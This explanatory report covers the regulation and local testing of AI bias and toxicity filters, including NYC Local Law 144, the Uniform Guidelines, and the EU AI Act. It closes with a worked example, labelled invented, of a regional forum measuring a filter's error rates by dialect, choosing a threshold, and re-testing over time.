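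The rule allows test data when an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but it doesn't define the phrase, so it is also unclear how much data is enough. Statistical significance normally describes a difference between groups, and an employer with no disparity might never find a significant one. In the department's examples, six months of use yields too little data and three years yields enough, but a large retailer could collect more applications in a week than a small firm does in three years.

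### What checks on compliance found

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, and outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether one was required. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues criticize the exemption for systems with human oversight, because research shows that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

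Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

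The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce more aggressively in general, with more money and staff.

A federal change could complicate the audits. The city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report their workforce's makeup to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July 2026, the EEOC proposed ending the requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*), and in December it voted 2–1 to do so (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The city's definition refers to categories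 that employers must report, so the department may need to write them into its own rule. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), published before the vote, lists no changes to the hiring-tool rules.

### Borrowing a validity study under the Uniform Guidelines

The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*), are much stricter about borrowed evidence. If a hiring test has an adverse impact on a group, the employer must validate the test and keep the records (HRCI, *Regulatory Agendas Released*, 2026). Agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, with some allowance for small numbers.

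Validating a test often means showing that its scores predict how well people do the job. Section 7 of the Guidelines allows an employer to borrow such a study from another workplace under three conditions:

- The study clearly shows that the test is valid.
- People in the two jobs do substantially the same major work, as job analyses at both workplaces confirm.
- The study examines fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant part of the borrower's labor market.

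Even then, the employer can't rely on the study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly. As an exception to the fairness condition, an employer that can't feasibly run its own fairness study may use a borrowed study that didn't examine fairness until evidence of unfairness appears or running its own becomes feasible.

The Guidelines cover only employment decisions, but their conditions would also be useful for bias filters. Under them, Perspective's tests on news comments could not have justified using it to measure incivility in politicians' tweets, because both the texts and the concept were different. The conditions would also have exposed the lack of dialect results. Section 9 does not allow a test's name, reputation, popularity or advertising as evidence of validity, so Perspective's wide use in research would not have counted.

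The Guidelines probably won't last much longer. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The opinion called their validation process "incomprehensible", according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The opinion doesn't have the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), but OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations.

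The EEOC planned to rescind the Guidelines in November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw "decades-old guidelines" on hiring, apparently the same ones, went to the White House for review. The rescission doesn't appear to be final as of early December. The White House's regulatory office has extended approval of the record-keeping requirements to June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

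The dispute is partly about who has to produce evidence. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the civil rights test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires. The Justice Department would instead presume that standard practices such as aptitude tests are legitimate unless someone proves otherwise. This would spare employers the cost of validating ordinary tests, but rejected applicants would have to find evidence about a tool they can't inspect.

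Title VII and Local Law 144 would remain in force if the Guidelines were rescinded. New York employers would still have to calculate impact ratios, because the city's rule cites the Guidelines but includes the full formula itself.

### Data for the place of use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most testing duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Article 10 requires their training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use. Raman and colleagues point out that an early draft required data to be complete and free of errors, but the final version requires this only "to the best extent possible".

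A provider that had tested a résumé screener only on Americans would therefore have trouble justifying its sale to French employers. But the Act doesn't require data from each customer. One test on applicants from across France might be enough for every employer there, even if applicants in Lille differ from those in Marseille. A screener that passed could still be biased in one of those cities, much as the income models satisfied parity in one US state and violated it in another.

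Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. A provider could use that qualification to leave out the group figures, which are the most useful.

Deployers have lighter duties and don't have to run their own bias test. Under Article 26, they must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score people's credit, must also assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use and identify the groups likely to be affected. In "similar cases", they may rely on an earlier assessment, including the provider's, but must update it if circumstances change. The Act doesn't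 define "similar". The conditions in the Uniform Guidelines would be a sensible starting point for deciding which cases qualify.

A deployer can also become a provider by giving a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, an employer that turned a general toxicity filter into a tool for rejecting applicants would take on the provider's duties.

These requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. An X-ray classifier would usually belong to the second category.

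The Omnibus also dealt with an obstacle to bias testing. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation, which testers need to calculate error rates for groups defined by those traits. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process this information when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show first that other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and delete the information afterwards.

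The European Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal moved this permission to a new Article 4a, extended it to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk, and weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The wider scope would matter for most bias filters, because they aren't high-risk. But Parliament and the Council amended the proposal before adopting it, so a deployer should check the adopted wording before collecting data on anyone's religion or ethnicity.

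### Which bias filters the laws cover

Both laws apply to systems that affect particular decisions about people. The table shows how they would probably treat the main uses of bias filters.

| Use | Local Law 144 | EU high-risk duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-weighting a hiring tool's answers | Yes, if the tool's output outweighs other criteria | Yes, as part of the hiring system |
| Re-weighting predictions of reoffending | No | Probably, as part of the system that courts or police use |
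| Moderating comments or blocking a chatbot's replies | No | Usually not |
| Cleaning training data or providing training rewards | No | Only indirectly, if the resulting model is part of a high-risk system |
| Grading other models | No | Usually not |

Even where the laws apply, they don't necessarily require a test of the filter itself. If an employer added Hall and colleagues' fairness reward model to a hiring tool, a New York auditor would calculate selection rates for the whole tool. The audit wouldn't show whether the reward model improved or worsened them.

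Perspective and Llama Guard would mostly fall outside both laws, even though they may affect far more people than a single hiring tool. For comment moderation, another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires many platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. It doesn't require separate figures for dialects or for the groups that comments mention.

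### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

At the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Raman and colleagues proposed a way to divide these duties. They focus on general-purpose AI, whose providers can't foresee every use. When nobody yet knows the context, they would have the law require each side to collect and share information rather than achieve particular outcomes, such as a minimum impact ratio of 0.8.

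| | Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose | Who uses the model, and in which fields | What the system is for, how it personalizes answers, and which social groups its users belong to |
| Investigate | Which biases persist after further training, and how to reduce them | How the system performs for different groups, before and after release |

Deployers would combine internal and external tests, using both real and synthetic data. New York's audit covers one combination, an external test that normally uses real data. Raman and colleagues would use real data for the main evaluation and synthetic data, such as translated dialect pairs, to help diagnose problems.

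The best argument for putting more of the burden on providers is that they control the model and usually have more money and expertise. A provider with 500 customers can run one test for all of them, many of whom couldn't afford their own. If the same flawed model screens applicants at many companies, one error could exclude a person from all of them, and no single employer would see the pattern. Some facts are also hard to discover from outside, such as Perspective's undocumented limit on text length.

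The argument for having deployers do the testing is that fairness depends on where and how people use a system. Raman and colleagues give the example of old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes. A model that can't reproduce racist language might be safer as a chatbot but useless for finding those clauses. A provider can't decide which behavior is right without knowing the use. The hospital studies also support testing by deployers, since a model's fairness in one hospital often didn't predict its fairness in another.

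If deployers must run the tests, collecting group labels could expose non-citizens or gay people to surveillance, and expensive requirements could drive small companies out of the market. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest limiting access to such data and scaling the duties to how severe and widespread the possible harm is, how it is distributed, and whether people can avoid the system. They reject computing power as the only threshold for these duties, because even a simple statistical model can discriminate in hiring. Such a threshold could also miss bias filters, which are often small.

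Providers of bias filters should probably do more than Raman and colleagues ask of general-purpose providers. A company that sells a toxicity filter knows roughly what the filter is for and can expect customers to use it on text that contains dialect, reclaimed slurs and harmless mentions of identity. It can measure both error rates on such text once and publish them for every customer. The deployer would then need to check only what the provider couldn't know, such as which groups use the service, how they write, and how often their posts are harmful.

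## How to test a bias filter on one's own population

This example uses an invented forum for a coastal region of the American South, and all figures about the forum are made up. Its users post 100,000 comments a month, about a fifth of them in AAL and around 30 in Gullah, a creole language of the same coast. Three moderators rely on user reports to find abuse. They are considering a toxicity filter whose developer reports a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

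Recent official guidance supports local testing but leaves deployers to set most of the numbers. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, recommends testing every system in conditions that reflect its real use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, describes a four-stage method organizations can use to design their own assessments. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, points out that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, proposed a process for evaluating detection tools without any concrete parameters. More platforms may soon need to decide how to test these tools, since Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on online safety announces a consultation next spring on using them against a broader range of harms.

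### The use and the costlier error

The forum would use the filter to hide any comment that scores above the threshold until a moderator has read it. A harmless comment hidden by mistake appears a few hours late, while a missed harmful one reaches readers immediately. After talking to regular users, the moderators decide that one missed harmful comment is as bad as ten harmless ones hidden by mistake. If the filter deleted comments without review, wrongly flagging a comment would do more harm, so the ratio should be lower.

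The moderators estimate that 2% of comments are harmful. Half the comments in the developer's test set were harmful. The table shows what the same filter would do with 100,000 comments at each rate.

| | Developer's test set | Forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 50% | 2% |
| Harmful comments held | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| Harmless comments held | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Precision | 89% | 14% |

The error rates are identical, but on the forum about six of every seven held comments would be harmless.

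Hu combines prevalence and the two kinds of error into an expected cost per comment:

$$R=(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}+\pi\lambda\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

Here π is the prevalence and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With λ = 10, the expected loss per comment is 0.138 with the filter and 0.2 without it, so the filter looks worthwhile. It would not be if λ were below about 6.

Comparisons between filters can leave out the option of using none. Hu compares models by weighted error and finds that OLMo-2-7B does best when harmful content is rare. But at 2% prevalence, with both kinds of error weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B's average error rates give a weighted error of 0.107, while flagging nothing gives 0.02.

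### Pass marks before results

The UK framework recommends writing down targets, such as the maximum acceptable error rate, at the start of a project. A deployer who sees the results first can easily settle on a pass mark that the filter already meets. Researchers rarely set fairness targets in advance. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 medical imaging studies and found none that reported a predefined fairness threshold.

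The forum chooses three:

- The filter holds at most 5,000 comments a month, which is all the moderators can read.
- It catches at least half of the harmful comments.
- Its false positive rate is less than 5 points higher for AAL than for other comments, and the whole 95% interval for that gap lies below 5 points.

If the forum had worded the last mark as "no significant difference", it could have made the filter more likely to pass by testing fewer comments.

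The forum also picks its groups at this stage. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends defining subgroups before validation, based on the decision at stake rather than the data. Where sample sizes allow, it also recommends reporting results for combinations of the two or three most relevant attributes.

### Which comments to sample, and how many

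The sample should come from a full month of the forum's own traffic and include comments that the filter would pass. If people labeled only the held comments, the forum could measure the filter's precision but not how much abuse it missed.

To estimate a false positive rate p to within a margin m, the forum needs this many harmless comments from each group:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.1\times0.9}{0.03^2}\approx385$$

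That is enough to estimate a 10% rate to within 3 points. Comparing two groups takes more, because both estimates are uncertain. To tell a rate of 10% from one of 15%, the number per group is:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx680$$

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 385 comments per group, it would detect the difference only about 56% of the time.

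The forum therefore takes 700 comments in AAL and 700 other comments, and expects about 686 in each group to be harmless. The formulas treat comments as independent, so the forum takes no more than three from any one user. Otherwise, a few prolific users could dominate a group's results.

Finding harmful comments is harder. The 1,400 comments would contain only about 28, or 14 per group. If the filter caught 11 of 14, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate would run from 52% to 92%. Reading more of the comments that the filter passes would be slow, because at the developer's error rates only about one in 220 of them would be harmful.

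### Who should label the comments

The forum pays AAL speakers among its users to label the comments in AAL, because outsiders may read them differently. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the targeted group rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic. So the forum couldn't use outsiders' labels and assume they were always too strict.

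Three people label each comment independently, and the forum keeps all three labels. People tend to disagree most about the harmful comments. In a pilot for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which studied hate speech against immigrants on TikTok, annotators were unanimous on 63% of the comments the majority called harmless, but only 30% of those it called anti-immigrant.

Suppose the forum collects 100 comments that at least two of its three labelers call harmful, and all three agree on 30 of them. The filter holds 28 of those 30 and 52 of the other 70. The true positive rate is 80% overall, but 93% for the clear cases and 74% for the disputed ones. Only two of the 20 misses are clear cases. If the forum had stored only the majority label, it couldn't have distinguished this filter from one that missed 20 clear cases.

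Regulators have started to look at labeling too. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) lists illustrative audit questions for tools that detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse. A developer needs labels from a diverse group of moderators to get full marks on the dataset question. The false positive rate is the only mandatory metric.

### Language models as labelers

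A language model could label the whole month's comments with little human effort. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on 7,838 texts, and 86.4% matched. In 748 of the mismatches, the model labeled a text hateful when people had not, and in only 270 it labeled a hateful text harmless.

These counts and the reported precision and recall imply that the model wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless texts. Most of its "hate" labels were still right because nearly half of the texts were hateful. With the same error rates on the forum, fewer than 10% of the model's "harmful" labels would be right. The forum would be testing its filter, which has a precision of 14%, against "harmful" labels that are wrong even more often than the filter's.

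*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* also found that language models over-flagged compared with both crowdworkers and an expert. The errors can vary by group as well. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models generally rated comments targeting gay people as hateful less readily than expected. For comments targeting Black people, some models did so too readily and others not readily enough. A gap measured with such labels could come from the labeler instead of the filter.

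One remedy is to have people label a random subset and correct the model's figures by the average difference between their labels and the model's. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness* cites a study by Krsteski and colleagues in which population estimates based on synthetic data had biases of 24% to 86%. Correcting the estimates with a small human sample reduced the bias to below 5%.

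The correction would remove the bias on the forum too, but it wouldn't save any labeling work. If people labeled 500 random comments and found that 2% were harmful, the margin of error would be 1.2 points. GPT-5-mini would call about 19% harmful, and correcting that figure with the same 500 labels would give 2% on average, with a margin of 3.4 points. The model disagrees with people so often that its labels add more noise than information. The correction saves work when the model's disagreements with people are rare compared with how much the human labels themselves vary, which is hard to achieve when only 2% of comments are harmful.

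The language model is better used to find comments for people to label. GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the hateful texts in the comparison. If it did as well on the forum, people could expect to find about 100 harmful comments by labeling 1,050 of the comments it marks, instead of 5,000 chosen at random. When the forum does this, the filter holds 80 of the 100 harmful comments, a true positive rate of 80% with an interval from 71% to 87%. This estimate leaves out harmful comments that the language model missed, but if the filter missed all of those too, its true positive rate would fall only to 73%.

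Before relying on a model for anything more, the forum should compare it with the people it would replace. It could use the design in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which asks models and people what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, then compares their estimates with the judgments of separate annotators. The comparison can be small. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) used 100 samples and 55 culturally diverse annotators to estimate how far people agree, which gives a realistic ceiling for a model's agreement with them.

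### Error rates by group, and a paired test

At the developer's threshold of 0.5, the random samples give these results:

| | AAL | Other comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless comments | 686 | 686 |
| Held by the filter | 123 | 55 |
| False positive rate | 17.9% | 8.0% |
| 95% interval | 15.2–21.0% | 6.2–10.3% |

The gap is 9.9 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 13.4, so the filter fails the third pass mark at this threshold. Since a fifth of the comments are in AAL, the overall false positive rate is 10%. This matches the rate the developer reported, which doesn't show the gap.

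AAL comments might also be about more heated topics, so the forum adds a paired test. Users who speak both varieties rewrite 280 harmless comments in the other variety. These pairs are enough to detect a 5-point difference with 80% power if the filter holds only the AAL version in 7% of pairs and only the other version in 2%. With two separate samples, the forum would need 680 comments in each.

The filter holds 27 comments only in their AAL version and 6 only in the other version, a difference of 7.5 points. Wording therefore seems to explain most of the gap. The rest could come from topics or chance, since the interval runs from 3.6 to 11.4 points. A third version with typos would help show whether the filter reacts to AAL or to any unfamiliar spelling.

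### Small groups and missing group data

The month's 30 Gullah comments are all harmless, and the filter holds none of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a filter makes no errors on n items, the 95% upper limit for its error rate is about 3/n. That limit is nearly 10% for 30 comments and about 3% for 100. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness* similarly warns that thirty human respondents can't support a strong claim in either direction.

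*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) suggests that when a clinical audit raises concerns about a subgroup, staff can collect more data, use "hierarchical shrinkage" in the meantime, or restrict the model's use. Shrinkage pulls a small group's estimate towards the overall rate. If the filter had held 6 of the 30 Gullah comments (20%), and the forum weighted the overall rate of 10% as if it came from 90 comments, the new estimate would be (6 + 9) / 120, or 12.5%.

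This makes the estimate less erratic, but it assumes that the filter treats Gullah much like everything else, and the forum is trying to find out whether it does. NIST reports that mixed models, which often use this kind of shrinkage, can measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, but its evidence comes from language model benchmarks, not from small groups of people. The forum decides to restrict use instead. It won't hold comments in Gullah, but it will keep labeling them. After a year it should have about 360 labeled comments, nearly enough to estimate a 10% rate to within 3 percentage points.

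The forum has no records of its users' race or language. To find comments in AAL, it asks AAL speakers to mark the dialect of 3,500 random comments, which takes a few seconds each. Labeling comments avoids profiling users, but dialect can be a clue to ethnicity, so legal limits on sensitive data may still apply. For a group that readers can't recognize from the text, such as a religious minority, the forum could run a voluntary survey, though the people who answer may not be typical of their group.

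An automatic dialect detector would be quicker but could hide part of the gap. Suppose 70% of the comments it marks as AAL really are AAL, as are 5% of the comments it doesn't mark. If the true false positive rates are 18% and 8%, the forum would measure 15% and 8.5%, a gap of 6.5 points instead of 10. That assumes the detector's mistakes are random. If it recognizes only the strongest dialect, and the filter does worst on those comments, the measured gap would be too large. It is safer to use the detector to find candidate comments and have AAL speakers check them.

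A poor proxy may also go unnoticed. *KAISEN* tested a tool that diagnoses the causes of unequal errors in simulated medical data. The tool was right in all 144 controlled cases but in none of the 48 with badly specified proxies, and nothing in its output revealed the failure. The tool's proxies may have little in common with a dialect detector, but the result is a good reason to check any proxy against people who know the answer.

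### Choosing a threshold

The filter failed at a threshold of 0.5, so the forum recalculates the filter's results at higher thresholds. The weighted error in the last column is the number of harmless comments held plus ten times the number of harmful ones missed.

| Threshold | Harmful comments held | False positive rate, AAL | False positive rate, other | Comments held per month | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
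| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 8% | 11,400 | 13,800 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 9% | 3% | 5,416 | 11,116 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 5% | 2% | 3,648 | 11,548 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 2% | 1% | 1,876 | 14,176 |

Having no filter would cost 20,000. A threshold of 0.7 has the lowest cost, but it gives the moderators too much to read and leaves a gap of 6 points. The forum chooses 0.8, which costs slightly more and meets all three marks. At 0.8 the gap is about 3 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.9. The second mark is less certain, because the filter held 55 of the 100 harmful comments and the true rate could be as low as 45%.

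Trying several thresholds on the same comments also makes the chosen one look a little better than it is. The forum should check that threshold on new comments before relying on it.

Biased labels can lead to a poor threshold even if the filter itself stays the same. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and Roschewitz (2025) simulated mislabeling of one group's breast scans. The true positive rate for that group was 0.898 when they set the threshold with correct labels, but 0.518 when they used the biased labels.

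Some deployers send uncertain cases to people instead of using a single cutoff. Hu found that this lowered every model's error rate on the remaining items, but it helped more when the model's confidence was a better predictor of its errors. When people reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Reviewing half of the comments would also be too much work for a forum with three moderators.

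### A silent month beside current practice

Next, the forum runs the filter silently for a month, as some hospitals do with clinical models. The filter holds no comments, and the moderators handle users' reports as usual. The labelers then read a fresh sample, so the forum can compare what happened with what the filter would have done.

It also tests a simpler option, a list of 50 slurs. Of the month's estimated 2,000 harmful comments, users reported 900.

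| | Comments held | Harmless ones | Harmful ones | Harmful ones that no user reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of slurs | 900 | 400 | 500 | 150 |
| Filter at 0.8 | 3,648 | 2,548 | 1,100 | 400 |

Users had already reported 700 of the 1,100 harmful comments that the filter caught, so its true positive rate greatly overstates its contribution. For each additional harmful comment caught, the filter would hold 6.4 harmless ones and the list 2.7. The filter is still slightly better because the forum's moderators consider a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. If they had considered it less than 8.6 times as bad, the list would have been better. This comparison does not count the benefit of hiding reported comments sooner, which matters if many people read them before a moderator does.

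A word list used for comparison with the filter would need its own error rates by group, because it can't tell a reclaimed slur from an attack. Under Ofcom's illustrative questions, a developer who compares a tool with a single alternative gets one point out of five, and full marks require testing several alternatives on real data.

A silent run can also expose technical faults. The forum could put an obvious insult at the end of a long, harmless comment and see whether the score changes. That test would have revealed Perspective's limit on text length. A silent run can't show how people will react when the filter starts to hold their comments, so the forum should watch whether AAL speakers post less after launch.

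The UK framework recommends ending the tests with a formal decision to proceed, proceed with conditions, or do more work. If a disparity remains, someone should accept it deliberately and record the reason. The forum proceeds on condition that comments in Gullah stay exempt, and it publishes the remaining 3-point gap.

### Fixing the version and testing again

The forum asks the provider for a version of the filter that won't change, and it saves 300 comments in both dialects to score every week. For benchmarks that add new models over time, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set like this and recording the date of every score. If the saved comments' scores change noticeably, the provider has probably changed the model, and the forum should repeat its tests before trusting the new version. Ofcom's questions also ask developers for fairness audits after retraining.

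Results can also change while the model stays the same, because users and topics change. The filter normally holds 3.6% of comments, and with 100,000 comments a month, chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than about 0.1 points. If it rose to 4.5%, something would have changed, but the cause could be more abuse or more false positives. Labeling 200 of the held comments would help show which.

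There is no established schedule for re-testing. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, say best practices for monitoring AI systems after deployment are still at an early stage. The UK framework gives quarterly tests and a yearly audit as examples, and Ofcom prefers studies that last more than a year. The forum decides to test a small sample every quarter and run the full test once a year, or sooner if the version changes. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which concerns tools that match known intimate images, recommends adjusting the amount of human review as errors emerge.

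If the owners open a second forum elsewhere, it will need its own test. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability* measured how much the predictions for a group depend on which of several similarly good models a hospital uses. The score ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the paper recommends repeating the audit at each site.

### A version for small organizations

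Many small organizations would say they can't afford all this. The forum's labelers judged 2,450 comments three times each, which takes about 61 hours at half a minute per judgment. Marking dialects and writing the pairs adds roughly 14 hours. At $25 an hour, the total is about $1,900, not counting the moderators' time. The UK framework recommends testing in proportion to the possible harm, so a filter that only delays comments needs less testing than one that bans people.

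A minimal test could use 100 comments that the filter flags, plus 100 random comments from each of the two largest groups. The filter runs for a week without acting on its flags, and two people label each comment, at least one of them from the group it concerns. The labeling takes about five hours. If only 14 of the 100 flagged comments were harmful, the confidence interval for the precision would run from 9% to 22%, enough to show that most flags are wrong. The random comments would probably be enough to detect a very large gap between the groups, such as false positive rates of 10% and 25%.

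They would miss a gap between 10% and 15% about four times out of five. They would also contain only about four harmful comments, far too few to estimate how much abuse the filter misses, and would give almost no information about smaller groups. Without pairs, the organization couldn't tell whether a gap came from dialect or topics.

Choosing between several filters may take less data than measuring one of them precisely. In Hu's tests, about 100 items from each benchmark were enough to get a stable ranking of the models and to tell whether each mainly over-flagged or under-flagged. But a random sample of forum comments would include far fewer harmful ones than the benchmarks did, and such a ranking doesn't show which model treats groups most evenly.

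An organization that can't spare five hours should not let the filter hide comments. It could still use the scores to decide which comments its moderators read first. A wrong score would waste some of the moderators' time or delay the removal of an abusive comment, but it wouldn't hide a legitimate one.
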